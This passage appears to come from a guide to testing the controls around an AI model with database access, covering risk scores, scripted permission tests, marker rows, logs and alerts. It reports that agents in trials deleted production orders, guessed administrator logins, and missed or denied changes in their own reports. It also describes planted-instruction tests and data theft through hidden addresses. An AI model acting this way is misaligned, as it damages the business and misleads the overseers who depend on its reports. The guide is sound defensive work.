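In one scenario, the developer asks the assistant to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The assistant writes an `UPDATE` but leaves out the payment condition, so it cancels every old booking, including paid ones. The website then tries to issue refunds, and the sales report is wrong.

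Two things have to happen for this to cause damage: the model must write a wrong statement, and the database must carry it out. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of each as low, moderate or high. They use the lower of the two for the scenario, because both have to happen, then combine it with the impact to get a score from 1 to 9:

| Configuration | Wrong statement | Database carries it out | Combined likelihood | Impact | Risk score |
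|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Moderate | High | Moderate | High | 6 (High) |
| Read-only role | Moderate | Low | Low | High | 3 (Moderate) |

The read-only role halves the score because it makes a wrong statement unlikely to do damage, though the model is no less likely to write one. Other scenarios need other controls. A query heavy enough that it could take down the website scores 9, and limits on queries reduce this to 3. The theft of customer data also scores 9, and to reduce this to 3 the developer has to restrict who can receive the assistant's emails and remove from its answers any addresses that carry hidden data. A read-only role would do neither, so under the method's rules the score for theft would remain 9.

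These scores are judgements. Van hamme and colleagues say that the likelihoods rely on experts' opinions, and they use only three levels to avoid false precision. The impact is also debatable, because they rate accidental damage to the database as moderate, but the scenario uses their high rating for deliberate damage. With a moderate impact, the score would fall from 4 to 2. On this scale, no scenario with a high impact can score below 3, even if the database refuses every write. The shop can use such ratings to decide what to test first, but it shouldn't treat a lower score as evidence that a control works.

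### Attempts that must fail

The shop's most important tests are requests that the assistant's login should not be able to carry out. A script, rather than the model, should send them. The Kafka and MongoDB trials showed that a model may fail to do damage only because it writes bad commands, and such a failure is not evidence that the permissions work. The result of a scripted request depends only on the configuration, so each test needs to run only once until something changes.

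| Attempt with the northern analyst's login | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Update a marker order in the underlying orders table | The database reports a missing permission |
| Read the underlying orders table | The database reports a missing permission |
| Run the function that pays refunds | The database reports a missing permission |
| Look up two marker orders, one northern and one southern | Only the northern order appears |
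| Run a query for longer than the time limit | The tool server cancels it |
| Contact the shop's outside test server from the sandbox | No request arrives |

The tester has to check why an attempt failed. If the tool server's filter blocks an `UPDATE`, the database never receives it, and the role's permissions remain untested. The tester should also send the same statement directly to the database, using the assistant's login in a session that allows writes. PostgreSQL would still refuse to update the `northern_orders` view simply because it joins two tables. An attempt on one of the underlying tables would be clearer evidence, because the error should name the missing permission.

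The shop should run the tests on a copy of the database with the same roles before running them in production, since an attempt that wrongly succeeds will change data. It should also check that the tests detect excess permissions. Kaya and colleagues deliberately damaged each of their databases to confirm that their software would detect the damage. Similarly, the shop can give the role permission to update orders in the copy and check that the script reports a failure.

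### Marker rows

Row-level security returns no error when it hides a row, so an empty result can mean either that the rule works or that the query was wrong. Testers can tell the difference by adding two marker orders, one from the northern region, which the account is allowed to see, and one from the southern region, which it is not. The query works if it returns the northern order, but the rule has failed if the southern order appears too.

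Marker rows can also reveal changes in production, because nobody has a reason to touch an invented order, while customers and staff constantly change real ones. A nightly script can compare each marker row with a stored copy and warn an administrator about any difference. Giving these orders a value of zero and leaving them out of customer counts keeps them from distorting the shop's reports.

Marker rows can still miss small losses. If one row in 50 is a marker and someone deletes k rows at random, the chance that no marker is among them is 0.98ᵏ, or about 82% for 10 rows and 13% for 100. In 19 of 612 trials where Kaya and colleagues asked the agent to repair a failing revenue report, it deleted production orders without affecting any markers. The shop can catch such losses on a test copy, where nobody else is working, by comparing every row.

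The same idea can help test confidentiality, which the database experiment did not measure. The researchers planned to record whether protected rows appeared in the agents' answers but never built that check. The shop could add a fictitious southern customer with a working email address used nowhere else. If the address appears in a northern analyst's results, a limit has failed. If the address receives an email, somebody has probably copied the customer list, although the email alone will not show whether they used the assistant.

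The shop can also add a marker ticket with a harmless instruction, such as telling AI systems to put a certain code word in their answers. If the word appears, the planted instruction has influenced the model. This tests the model's behaviour, so one pass proves little, and the shop should try many different tasks and wordings. Repeating the same test adds less information. When the researchers ran identical database tasks three times, each model had the same result for permanent loss in 94% to 96% of cases.

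### Logs that identify the user

After an incident, the shop needs to know who asked what and which queries the assistant then ran, and the assistant's own account is not reliable enough for this. In the database experiment, at least 20% of the trials that caused damage ended without a usable report of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns. In at least 4% of the reports that agents did write, they missed or denied the change.

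The tool server should give each question a number and record it with the employee's name, the model version, the tool calls, the database role, and whether the database accepted each query. The database log should include the same number. With a shared service account, only this number connects a query to a person, so the tool server, not the model, has to set it. The assistant's login should have no access to either log.

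The shop should test these records too. An employee can ask a question about a marker order, and an administrator can then use only the logs to try to identify the employee, the question and every query. If a query is missing, part of the system is probably not logging.

A search can also miss records that someone forgot to include. Anthropic at first overlooked the fourth incident in its security tests because its search left out a set of transcripts from tests that were also connected to the internet. In a wider search, a first scan for simple signs such as public web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The shop can do the same on a small scale, with a simple rule to pick out unusual queries and a person to examine them.

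### Alerts

An alert for every refused query would soon become a nuisance. In most of the systems, between 12% and 58% of the experiment's trials with the restricted login contained at least one refusal, although this count included some failed logins and typing errors. A wrong guess at a table name is usually part of an attempt to answer the question. The shop can review ordinary refusals once a week and look for sudden increases or for one employee with far more than the others.

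A few events should alert an administrator immediately:

- a marker row changes, or a southern marker appears in a northern analyst's results;
- the assistant's login successfully changes any business data;
- someone tries to log in from the tool server under a name that it does not normally use;
- the assistant's role gains a permission.

The alert for unfamiliar logins would have caught the guessed administrator names in the experiment. It should cause few false alarms because the tool server has a fixed list of logins. The shop should trigger every alert on purpose from time to time to make sure the message reaches someone on duty.

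### Retests and permission drift

Permissions can grow through many small decisions, a process known as permission drift. For example, a developer might give the assistant temporary access to an extra table and forget to remove it, or an administrator might add the assistant's role to a group that later gains the right to update stock. Each decision may have been sensible, but nobody has approved the combined result.

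To catch this, the shop can keep an approved list of everything the role can read or run, including permissions it inherits from groups. A nightly script compares the database with that list and reports differences. The data owner then removes the new permission or approves it with an expiry date. The script should not update the list itself, because that would approve changes without review.

Other changes call for different tests:

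| Change | What it can affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or system prompt | Responses to refusals and planted instructions | Varied tasks with marker tickets and requests for forbidden changes |
| A new tool or tool-server version | Filters, available tools, logins and logging | All forbidden attempts, both through the tool server and directly |
| A new table, column, view or function | What the role can read or run | The permission list, forbidden attempts and marker orders from every region |

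The scripted attempts should take only minutes, so the shop can run them all every night and after each change. The trials with a model take longer and cost more, but the shop should finish them before employees start using a new version. If a vendor can update the model without notice, the shop should choose a fixed version where possible or run a small set of these trials every week.

The shop also has to decide in advance what happens when a test fails. If a forbidden write succeeds, an administrator should block the assistant's login before looking for the cause. In PostgreSQL, withdrawing the right to log in stops new connections but leaves existing ones open, so the administrator has to close those too.
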